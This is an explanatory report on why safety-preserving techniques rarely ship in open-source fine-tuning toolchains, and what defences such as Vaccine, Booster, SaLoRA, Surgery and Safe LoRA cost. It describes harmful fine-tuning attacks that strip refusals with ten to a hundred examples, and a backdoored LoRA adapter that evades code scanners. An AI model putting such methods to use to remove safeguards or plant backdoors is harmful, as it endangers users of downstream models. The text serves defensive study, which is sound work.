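# What determines whether safety techniques get adopted in open-source fine-tuning toolchains

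## What is a fine-tuning toolchain, and why does safety depend on it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset to change what the model does. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model to draft discharge letters, and a software firm might teach one its own programming interface. The starting point is often an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. Most open-weight chat models are also aligned, which means their developers trained them before release to follow instructions and refuse requests the developers consider harmful. The same weights produce both the refusals and the useful answers, so training meant to change one can also change the other.

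A fine-tuning toolchain is the set of libraries, scripts, model files and services that people use to fine-tune a model. Few users write training code from scratch. They call a library, which calls another library, and they accept most of the default settings, which the libraries' maintainers choose. Whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests therefore depends partly on decisions that the user didn't make and may not know about.

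### One job from start to finish

Suppose a small company wants an assistant that answers questions about its billing software. It has 2,000 past support conversations and one rented graphics processor (GPU), and it starts with an aligned open-weight chat model.

The model comes from a hub, a website that stores and distributes model files. The best-known hub belongs to Hugging Face, which also maintains most of the libraries used in a fine-tuning job. The download includes the model's weights, a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes (tokens), and usually a chat template. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads these files and builds the model in memory.

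The next step is to format the data. The company's conversations are lists of messages, each with a role: system, user or assistant. The model reads one continuous run of tokens, so the chat template turns each list into text and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. These tokens vary by model, with Mistral-7B-Instruct marking the start and end of a user's message and Zephyr-7B marking the speaker's role. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

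Training every weight of a large model takes more memory than the company has, so it attaches LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and learning a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than either dimension. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the first step. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the number of trainable parameters falls from about 16.8 million to about 131,000, or 0.8% of the original. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *PEFT*, a library for parameter-efficient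 fine-tuning, is the toolchain layer that implements this method.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the original weights are frozen. LoRA adds a learned correction to the output of each layer it modifies, and the sum determines whether the model answers or refuses. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained with LoRA, and their measure of harmful output still rose substantially as they mixed more harmful examples into the data.

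The training itself is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers. For each token in an example answer, the trainer computes the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens, then adjusts the trainable weights to raise that probability. Training minimizes the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The loss doesn't measure whether the model keeps its earlier behaviour, so if none of the 2,000 billing conversations includes a refusal, nothing in the loss penalizes the model for ceasing to refuse.

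TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, runs the SFT step. In the shortest script in its *SFT Trainer* documentation, the user supplies only a model name and a dataset. One more argument attaches LoRA. The trainer automatically applies the chat template to conversational data and uses defaults for everything else.

Each trainer in TRL is a "light wrapper" around the general trainer in Transformers, according to the package page for Hugging Face's *TRL*. Other tools are built on TRL, including Axolotl, which lets users describe a run in a configuration file, and Unsloth, which speeds up training and reduces its memory use. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a post announcing the library's first stable release, reports that renamed arguments and changed defaults in TRL spread at once to the projects built on it. A safety-preserving method (a technique meant to keep or restore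 a model's safety behaviour through fine-tuning) could spread the same way if it were a default in TRL. It would not reach everyone, because LLaMA-Factory, another popular tool, relies on TRL for several methods but has its own trainer for SFT.

The sizes of these audiences are hard to measure. According to Hugging Face's post, TRL is downloaded 3 million times a month from the main Python package index and LLaMA-Factory only 25,600 times. But LLaMA-Factory has 69,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, while TRL has 17,800. Hugging Face acknowledges in the post that most deployments are private, so neither count shows how many people train models with either tool.

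When training ends, the company saves the result and can upload it to the hub with one command. It can publish the small matrices $A$ and $B$ alone, as an adapter that others attach to the same base model, or merge them into the original weights and publish a complete model. Hugging Face counts more than 130,000 public models on the hub that were trained with TRL. Anyone who downloads the billing assistant also gets any change the training made to its refusals. The company may not know about such a change, because the standard SFT log records the loss, the token accuracy, the size of the weight updates and similar quantities, none of which measures refusal.

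### Training against a reference model

SFT is the commonest way to fine-tune, but two other methods matter here because they can include an explicit brake on change. Both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model produces answers, a scoring function rewards them, and training raises the expected reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

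$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $r$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the reference model. It measures that drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and at $\beta = 0$ only the reward remains.

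Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model toward this objective without using a separate reward model or generating answers during training. Each prompt in the dataset comes with a better and a worse answer, and training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them, measured relative to the reference model. If a user of TRL doesn't specify a reference model, TRL uses the model as it was before training, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation.

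In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward function scores each one, for instance by checking a sum. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The full GRPO loss also includes a KL penalty, but TRL sets the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.0 by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation explains this default by citing several studies that found the penalty inessential for this kind of training. According to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, setting $\beta$ to zero also saves memory and speeds up training because the software doesn't load a reference model.

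Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty on the grounds that it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. Nobody designed it to protect refusals, and it measures drift only on the training prompts. A model trained on arithmetic could stay close to its reference on those prompts, and so incur little penalty, yet still come to answer harmful requests differently.

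### The finding that made this a safety question

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affected the refusals of two aligned models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's hosted fine-tuning service, which trains a model on the user's data on OpenAI's machines. They tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's official recipe, updating all the weights. They then wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of instructions whose answers scored 5.

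The deliberate attack used 10 to 100 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, with five passes over the data. The accidental case used one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. People commonly use these public datasets to improve helpfulness.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
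|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2 it took five updates of the weights.

The harmless-data rows matter more for a toolchain because a better default could help the billing company, which isn't trying to remove refusals. Someone who is trying to remove them will switch off any protection in an open library. The company's model would also probably lose much less safety than one trained on harmful data. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 still avoided the worst grade on more than four in five harmful instructions.

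Both models are now outdated, but work from 2026 still finds the effect in newer ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that purely benign samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, though results vary greatly between models. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of three to eight billion parameters. It found comparatively modest safety losses from ordinary harmless datasets but large ones from harmless data designed to weaken safety.

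Wang and colleagues point out that some of the datasets earlier studies treated as benign contain examples that content moderation flags, so part of the effect those studies reported may come from impure data. The task also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, its harmful score hardly changed, but they had chosen a low learning rate (the size of each training step) partly because it kept that score down. A user cannot tell the risk from looking at the data, and screening for toxic text does not help much, since benign examples pass the screen. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also raises this difficulty.

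Qi and colleagues suggested that hosted services could mix safety examples into every customer's data, and that open-source trainers could do so by default. An open library cannot make a safety-preserving method mandatory, because its users can edit the code, so the most it can do is turn the method on by default.

### Two meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" appears often in the documentation of these tools. It can refer to how the trained model behaves, such as whether it declines a request for malware. Much of the time, though, it has nothing to do with refusals. It can also refer to whether loading a file can harm the user's machine, since some older formats for storing weights allow a file to run hidden code when it opens. The safetensors format addresses only the danger to the machine, so a file in that format can be safe to open and still contain a model that will answer any request.

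A single file on the hub can raise both concerns. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes an adapter with a backdoor, a hidden rule that triggers bad behaviour on particular inputs, and waits for others to download and merge it. The adapter need not run any code of its own. The damage appears only in the merged model's output, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect it.

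### Four levels of adoption

A method can exist for years without reaching the company in the billing example. There are several levels of adoption, and the lowest is "research code only", where the method exists only in the repository that accompanies a paper and a user has to add it to a training script by hand. LoRA started at this level, as a package that Hu and colleagues released with their paper.

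A documented recipe is a worked example in a library's documentation or sample scripts. The user copies and adapts it, but the library has no setting that turns it on. For example, TRL's documentation has a recipe for reshaping a medical question-and-answer dataset into the format the trainer expects.

An opt-in setting is included in the library but stays off until the user turns it on. LoRA is at this level in TRL, where the trainer updates the whole model unless the user supplies a LoRA configuration. Methods in TRL's experimental module are a weaker form of opt-in, because the maintainers may change or remove them in any release.

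A default operates unless the user turns it off. The same technique can have different levels within one library. In TRL, for example, DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model by default, while GRPO makes this comparison through a KL penalty that the user must turn on. The standard SFT loss, which the billing company used, has no such term.

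## How do the methods for preserving safety work, and what do they add to a training run?

Safety-preserving methods differ most in when they act. Some change how a developer aligns the model before release, so that later training does less damage. Others change the fine-tuning run itself, and others repair the weights afterwards. A survey by Huang and colleagues lists 11 methods that act during alignment, 17 that act during fine-tuning, 9 that act after it, and one that filters the pre-training text.

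The timing also determines who has to do the extra work. Much of this research assumes a hosted fine-tuning service whose operator also aligned the model and so controls every stage. The billing company from the earlier example downloads a model that someone else has aligned, so it can only change the fine-tuning run and what happens afterward.

### Before fine-tuning: Vaccine and Booster

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called its hidden embedding, and passes the result to the next layer. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tracked these embeddings on alignment data, which consists of harmful requests paired with safe answers. Fine-tuning on partly harmful data moved the embeddings, and a larger share of harmful data moved them further. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this drift causes the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

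Vaccine disturbs the embeddings on purpose during alignment, so that the refusals can survive a disturbance later. It searches for weights $w$ that keep the loss on the alignment data low even under the worst disturbance $\epsilon$ of limited size:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss when the trainer adds $\epsilon$ to the embeddings, and $\rho$ caps the size of the disturbance. Each training step has three parts:

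1. The trainer runs a batch of alignment data forward through the model, then works backward to find the gradient for each layer's embeddings. The gradient is the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest.
2. It scales these gradients so that their combined length is $\rho$. The disturbance for layer $l$ is $\epsilon_l = \rho\,\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}\,/\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|$, where $e_l$ is that layer's embedding.
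3. It runs the same batch forward again, adding $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer, and works backward a second time. Only this gradient updates the weights.

An ordinary step has one forward and one backward pass, so Vaccine roughly doubles the work. Someone also has to choose $\rho$. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score (the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe) fell from 54.4% to 44.2%. Accuracy on the user's task also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%.

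Booster simulates the attack itself. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, use alignment data together with harmful data, in which the answers comply with the requests, and minimize

$$f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The function $f$ is the loss on the alignment data and $h$ is the loss on the harmful data. The weights inside the last $h$ are those the model would have after one step of length $\alpha$ towards harmful behaviour, so the large bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step. Keeping it small makes training on harmful data less effective, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to the alignment loss.

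Each Booster step needs three gradients: one on the alignment data, one on the harmful data at the current weights, and one on the harmful data at the displaced weights. The exact calculation would also involve second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so Booster leaves them out by treating one term as a constant. The main experiments used 5,000 harmful examples, but 50 worked about as well, while 20 were too few. Results are more sensitive to $\lambda$. The harmful score was 5.2% at $\lambda=20$ and 77.2% at $\lambda=100$, compared with about 34% after ordinary alignment.

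Neither method adds anything to the user's own fine-tuning run. The extra work happens once, and Huang and colleagues argue that this makes it acceptable, because one aligned model can serve as the starting point for millions of fine-tuning requests. That reasoning suits a hosted service or a developer such as Meta, but not a library whose users start from a finished chat model. The library could run a hardening stage before every job, but then each user would repeat work that was supposed to happen only once.

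### During fine-tuning: safety examples in the data

The simplest way to keep a model refusing harmful requests during fine-tuning is to add such requests, paired with refusals, to the training data. The SFT loss then trains the model to refuse, and the trainer's code stays the same.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) established this approach for open instruction-tuned models. A small set of carefully designed safety examples made the models much safer, but too many made them overly cautious, a problem known as over-refusal. According to *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the effective amount in that work was only 3% of the training data.

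A user can add safety examples to the dataset, which lengthens the run, or replace some task examples with safety examples and keep the total fixed. *GR-SAP* (2026) takes the second approach, drawing $rN$ of the $N$ training examples from a synthetic safety dataset and the other $(1-r)N$ from the user's task. Its default of $r=0.1$ was enough to retain alignment in its tests. With 16,000 examples in total, the model trains on 1,600 safety examples and 14,400 task examples. The run takes no more steps than before, but it includes 10% fewer task examples.

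A fixed number of safety examples becomes too weak as the user's dataset grows. Hsu and colleagues tested mixing with ten safety examples, 10% of the size of a 100-example harmful dataset, and kept the number at ten when they trained on the 50,098 records of Alpaca. Ten examples are 0.02% of that dataset, whereas 3% would have been about 1,500. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse fell only from 87% to 80%. Huang and colleagues consider it a general weakness of mixing that the computation grows in line with the user's data, but safety examples kept at 3% of the data still add only 3% of the computation.

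Finding the right safety examples is harder than training on them. Mixing in random safety examples gave inconsistent results in *DataRx* (2026), which attributes this to prompts the model already refuses, because training on them mostly reinforces what it does anyway. Examples that expose a weakness teach more, but finding them requires generating and grading answers to many harmful prompts before training starts. Adding more safety data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes one kind of misalignment that models learn from well-behaved data in the wrong setting. It persisted even with four times as much general safety data as task data.

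### During fine-tuning: SaLoRA and Surgery

Other methods leave the user's dataset alone and limit what training can change. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do this by modifying LoRA. Before training, they run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the aligned model and record the output of each layer that will get an adapter. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, then finds the directions in which those outputs are largest. They keep the top 32 directions as the columns of a matrix $U$ and compute

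$$C = I - UU^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by $C$ removes whatever part of it lies along those 32 directions. SaLoRA places $C$ after the two trainable LoRA matrices, so the adapter contributes $CBAx$ to a layer instead of $BAx$. Whatever $A$ and $B$ learn, the adapter can't add anything along the directions that matter most for harmful prompts. The protection isn't complete, because adapters in earlier layers still alter the input $x$ that later layers receive.

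The restriction makes training harder. SaLoRA with the usual LoRA starting values did worse than plain LoRA in a test on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore compute the starting values of $A$ and $B$ from a sample of the user's data and subtract their initial effect from the frozen weights, so the model behaves the same when training begins. The saved adapter has to include those starting values, which doubles its size, but the increase is small because most published adapters take up only tens of megabytes.

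SaLoRA needs far less safety data than mixing does when the dataset is large, and it can reuse the same 300 prompts for every job. The number of protected directions is a hyperparameter (a setting that someone must choose before training), although Li and colleagues say that SaLoRA requires no additional ones. Storing $C$ in full for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer would take 16.8 million numbers, as many as the layer's own weights. Storing only $U$ takes 131,000 and gives the same result.

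Surgery, a method from February 2026, works on attention. An attention head is the part of a layer that decides how much each token draws on the other tokens in the text. In many heads a large share of this attention falls on a single token, usually the first one, even though it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, define a head's sink value $\alpha_h$ as the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink, and compare it on two kinds of text:

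$$d_h=\alpha_h(X_{\text{harmful}})-\alpha_h(X_{\text{refusal}})$$

$X_{\text{harmful}}$ pairs harmful prompts with compliant answers, and $X_{\text{refusal}}$ pairs them with safe ones. Liu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on more harmful data had more heads with a positive $d_h$. In one case the count went from 553 to 580 as the harmful share rose from zero to half. Surgery penalizes those heads during fine-tuning by minimizing

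$$f(w)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

where $f$ is now the ordinary loss on the user's data and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. At each step the trainer draws three batches, one of user data, one of harmful data and one of refusals. It computes the attention statistics on the last two and adds the gradient of the penalty to the ordinary gradient.

Surgery's measured effect is better supported than the explanation for it. A shift of 27 heads is small, and Liu and colleagues describe their experiment of switching heads off as reducing harmful behaviour in one place and increasing it in another. The method also requires a harmful dataset, a refusal dataset and a value for $\lambda$, which they recommend setting to 300. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the harmful score, from 11.3% to 22.2%, and lowered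 task accuracy by four points.

### After fine-tuning: Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA needs no safety data and no extra training. It relies on the fact that developers of open-weight models often publish two versions: a base model, which only continues text, and an aligned chat model. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

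They call $V$ the alignment matrix, and they assume that it captures the direction in which alignment moved the weights. It also captures everything else the developer taught the chat model, such as how to hold a conversation. From $V$ they build a matrix that maps any update into the space that $V$ spans. There is an exact formula and a faster one:

$$\hat{C}=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

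The denominator $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Once the user has finished an ordinary LoRA run, Safe LoRA takes the learned update $\Delta W$ for each layer and measures how similar it is to its own projection:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\;\|C\,\Delta W\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, so the expression is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine falls below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise, it leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged.

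The exact formula has a flaw. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapt in Llama-2-7B are square, and for a square $V$ the inverse in the formula exists only if $V$ is invertible. The formula then reduces to the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues still report a strong protective effect from this version, possibly because of rounding error in inverting a nearly singular matrix. The faster formula does change the update, although it isn't strictly a projection. It keeps more of an update in the directions that alignment changed a lot and shrinks the rest towards zero.

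Safe LoRA's main requirement is a second checkpoint, the base version of the chat model. Li and colleagues object that the method can't work when the user has no access to that version, and that its results depend on its settings. The most important setting is the threshold, $\tau$. On a dialogue-summary task with some harmful examples mixed in, Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the adapted layers in Llama 2 and about 35% in Llama 3, and they found that projecting more layers tended to reduce usefulness. *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to search for $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.0 when it used Safe LoRA as a baseline.

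### What the papers measured

The Vaccine, Booster, SaLoRA and Surgery papers each compare their method with an ordinary run. The Safe LoRA paper gives only the time needed to build the matrix. All these figures come from the people who proposed the methods, and they are for research code that nobody had tuned for speed in a production library.

| Method | What the figures cover | Time, ordinary → with method | GPU memory, ordinary → with method |
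|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | one alignment step, Llama-2-7B | 0.37 s → 0.73 s | 38.45 GB → 38.57 GB |
| Booster | whole alignment run, Llama-2-7B | 0.54 h → 1.86 h | 49.3 GB → 57.9 GB |
| SaLoRA | one pass over Alpaca, including preparation | 2.95 h → 3.10 h | not reported |
| Surgery | whole fine-tuning run, all weights | 0.19 h → 0.24 h | 97.4 GB → 102.5 GB |
| Safe LoRA | building the matrix after training | 0.0086 s (fast) or 2.17 s (exact) added | one layer loaded at a time |

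The methods vary widely in how much training time they add. Booster more than triples the alignment run, while SaLoRA lengthens fine-tuning by about 5% and Surgery by about 26%. Some other methods slow training much more than any in the table. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, SafeGrad took 1.47 hours, while ordinary fine-tuning took 0.19.

Memory figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticizes Vaccine for a significant memory overhead, because the GPU has to hold activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer. It proposes disturbing only selected layers. Yet the Vaccine paper measured an increase of 0.12 gigabytes. Both can be right, since ordinary training in that experiment already took 38 gigabytes, well above what a consumer graphics card has. A method that skips layers could need less memory than ordinary training.

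Lisa, another fine-tuning-stage method, shows the same dependence. In the Booster paper's experiments, which trained LoRA adapters, it added no measurable time and about 5 gigabytes of memory. In the Surgery paper's experiments, which updated every weight, it more than doubled the time and added 51 gigabytes. The difference is plausible because Lisa penalizes the distance between the current weights and an earlier state, so it has to keep a copy of whatever it trains, and an adapter is far smaller than a whole model. Overhead measured on full fine-tuning can therefore greatly overstate what a method would add to a LoRA run.

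### A worked example: 1,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model

The figures in this example are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured. Suppose a user trains a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each step covers 16 examples of 512 tokens, or 8,192 tokens in total.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With LoRA the backward pass takes about two more, because the trainer passes the gradient back through the frozen weights but doesn't compute updates for them. One step therefore takes

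$$4 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 8{,}192 \approx 2.6\times10^{14}\ \text{operations}$$

On a data-centre GPU that sustains 260 trillion operations a second, a step takes one second and the run takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the run costs 83 cents.

The run uses 16,000 examples, so adding 3% safety data means 480 more examples and 30 more steps. A second forward and backward pass over the same batch doubles the computation in each step. The projection estimate assumes adapters on two matrices per layer, as in the Safe LoRA experiments, for a total of 64 matrices. Hsu and colleagues give a single time for each formula without specifying whether it covers one matrix or all of them, so the table uses the higher estimate, treating each time as covering one matrix and multiplying it by 64.

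| Addition to the run | Extra time | Share of the run | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% safety data, added to the task data | 30 s | 3% | 2.5 cents |
| 3% safety data, replacing task data | 0 s | 0% | nothing |
| Second forward and backward pass at every step | 1,000 s | 100% | 83 cents |
| Projection once at the end, fast formula | 0.6 s | 0.06% | under 0.1 cents |
| Projection once at the end, exact formula | 139 s | 14% | 12 cents |

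For the fast projection, obtaining the second checkpoint takes longer than the calculation. A base model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each is a 16-gigabyte file, which takes a little over two minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The user has to download each model only once.

Fixed preparation time adds proportionally more to a short run. SaLoRA adds 5% to a run of nearly three hours, and most of that is 0.12 hours (about 7 minutes) of preparation. If preparation took as long for a 17-minute job, it would add 43%. A library could avoid part of this by distributing precomputed safety matrices for popular models, but it couldn't do the same for the starting values, which depend on each user's data.

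Surgery processes two additional batches at every step, yet Liu and colleagues measured only 26% more time. The added time depends on how much text goes through the extra passes, which a method can limit by using small batches or applying its check only at some steps.

### How much can compute cost explain?

At these costs, there is little reason to think that safety methods are simply too expensive for fine-tuning libraries. Two and a half cents would not deter the billing company from adding safety data, and it would hardly notice a projection that takes less than a second. Even the second pass would cost it less than a dollar. The same percentage matters more to a hosted service. At 10,000 jobs of this size a day, a second pass would cost about $8,300 a day and 3% safety data about $250.

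Library maintainers also accept substantial overhead when it serves the training objective. TRL's DPO trainer uses a reference model by default, even though, by the same arithmetic, this increases the compute per step by about half. Each answer also needs a forward pass through the frozen reference model, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual four.

Added memory is a more likely obstacle to adoption than added time, because a run that takes 26% longer still finishes, while one that exceeds the card's memory even slightly fails at once. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter leaves 8 gigabytes free on a 24-gigabyte consumer card, and Booster's measured increase of 8.5 gigabytes would exceed that on its own. Users who choose a tool because it fits a model onto a small card would have good reason to reject a default that uses this much more memory. This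 argument doesn't apply to safety data, which adds examples without making the batches larger, or to Safe LoRA, which works through the layers one by one after training.

The papers' overhead tables leave out the work of tuning. Suppose the user tries ten values of Safe LoRA's threshold and checks each against the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, with answers of 300 tokens. Generating those 990,000 tokens takes about eight minutes at an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, which is half as long as the training run and hundreds of times as long as the projection. The user must then grade 3,300 answers and test each version on the actual task. This still takes little machine time, but it requires test prompts, a grader and some idea of what result is acceptable, none of which an ordinary SFT run involves.

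Compute can therefore help explain why methods that need extra passes at every step, such as Booster and SafeGrad, are mostly confined to research code. It can't explain why popular libraries also lack lighter methods, such as safety-data mixing and Safe LoRA. If compute were the main barrier, the lighter methods would be much further along in those libraries than the heavier ones.

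## Which safety methods ship in popular libraries, and at what level?

TRL's documentation lists 72 papers and posts whose methods users can apply with the library, and none has the stated purpose of preserving a model's existing safety behaviour. NVIDIA, which publishes the NeMo training tools, offers data filters, safety tests and recipes for safety training, but these are separate tools that an ordinary fine-tuning job doesn't run unless the user adds them.

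The table shows the adoption level of five kinds of safety measures in TRL, PEFT and NeMo. "None found" means the guides in the first row describe no such feature, though the code may still have one. "Not checked" means the question is open.

| | TRL | PEFT | NVIDIA NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides and versions | Paper index, development version after 1.10.0 (August 2026); customization guide, 1.13.0 (September 2026) | LoRA guide and methods overview, 0.20.0 | NeMo Evaluator catalogue, 0.2.5; safety recipe; announcements from December 2026 |
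| Method built to preserve refusals | None found | None among nine LoRA options | Not checked |
| Safety examples mixed into the user's data | None found | Not applicable | Not checked; documented recipe for separate safety training |
| Screening of training data | None found | Not applicable | Opt-in: NeMo Curator |
| Safety test after training | None found; the user can plug in a test | Advice to measure retained knowledge | Opt-in: garak, Model Risk Bench |
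| Warning that fine-tuning can weaken safety | None found | Warning about lost knowledge | Not checked |

Two rows don't apply to PEFT because it attaches adapters to a model and leaves data handling to other libraries. The table omits safe file formats, which protect the user's machine but don't affect refusals.

The inventory also omits Axolotl, Unsloth, LLaMA-Factory, the reinforcement learning libraries verl and OpenRLHF, and Meta's Llama recipes, so it doesn't show whether any of them ships a safety-preserving method. Axolotl and Unsloth build on TRL, so the TRL column partly indicates what they include, but either could add a feature of its own. The inventory will go out of date quickly. TRL went from version 1.10 to 1.13 in the less than three weeks between the two dates in its column.

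### What TRL's 72 entries are for

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* links each method in TRL to the paper or post it comes from, usually with the settings that reproduce it. The counts below follow the index's headings, with related headings combined.

| Purpose | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 29 | DPO, KTO, SimPO |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward, mostly for reasoning | 25 | GRPO, DAPO, PPO |
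| Distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model | 7 | GKD, MiniLLM |
| Better or faster SFT | 5 | DFT, sequence packing |
| Training reward models | 3 | process supervision |
| Training fewer parameters | 2 | LoRA, DoRA |
| Splitting a model's memory across GPUs | 1 | ZeRO |
| Keeping existing safety behaviour | 0 | |

Eighteen of the 72 entries in the index rely on trainers in TRL's experimental module, where a method can be new and have few users, so the index isn't limited to popular or settled techniques. Safety-preserving methods are also missing from those 18 entries.

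New research can also become a default in TRL. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers while another updates the weights, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Three entries correct for this mismatch by weighting each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, and some versions cap extreme ratios or discard the text that produced them. TRL applies such a correction by default when the user generates answers with vLLM, a fast text-generation program. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model gave a more accurate way to estimate the KL penalty, and by August 2026 TRL used that estimate by default in any GRPO run with the penalty turned on.

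Several entries address unwanted side effects of training. LUSPO corrects a bias against long answers in one reinforcement learning method, while LD-DPO and an entry based on the Tülu 3 models correct DPO's sensitivity to length. Another entry penalizes repetitive text, and RPO limits over-optimization, in which a model earns a high reward without giving better answers. Unlike the loss of refusals, another side effect of training, these problems show up in the task the user is training for. A billing assistant that rambles or repeats itself, for example, is visibly worse at its job.

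Only two entries mention harmlessness. One summarizes the four stages of DeepSeek-R1's training, the last of which covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its sample code reproduces the reasoning stages, with one reward for accuracy and one for format, but leaves out the harmlessness stage.

The other is TR-DPO, which improved harmlessness, coherence and helpfulness in tests on an Anthropic preference dataset. TR-DPO changes DPO by updating the reference model during training. With the settings in the index, TRL blends the model being trained into the reference every 512 steps, at a weight of 0.6. After one update, the reference is 60% new model and 40% old, so it no longer holds the model close to its aligned starting point. Training can still make the model more harmless if the preference data rewards harmless answers, but if the data is about something else, TR-DPO limits drift from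 that starting point less than ordinary DPO does.

### Training safety in and keeping it there

DPO is an alignment algorithm, and developers do use it to make models safer. Whether it has that effect in a particular run depends on the data. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

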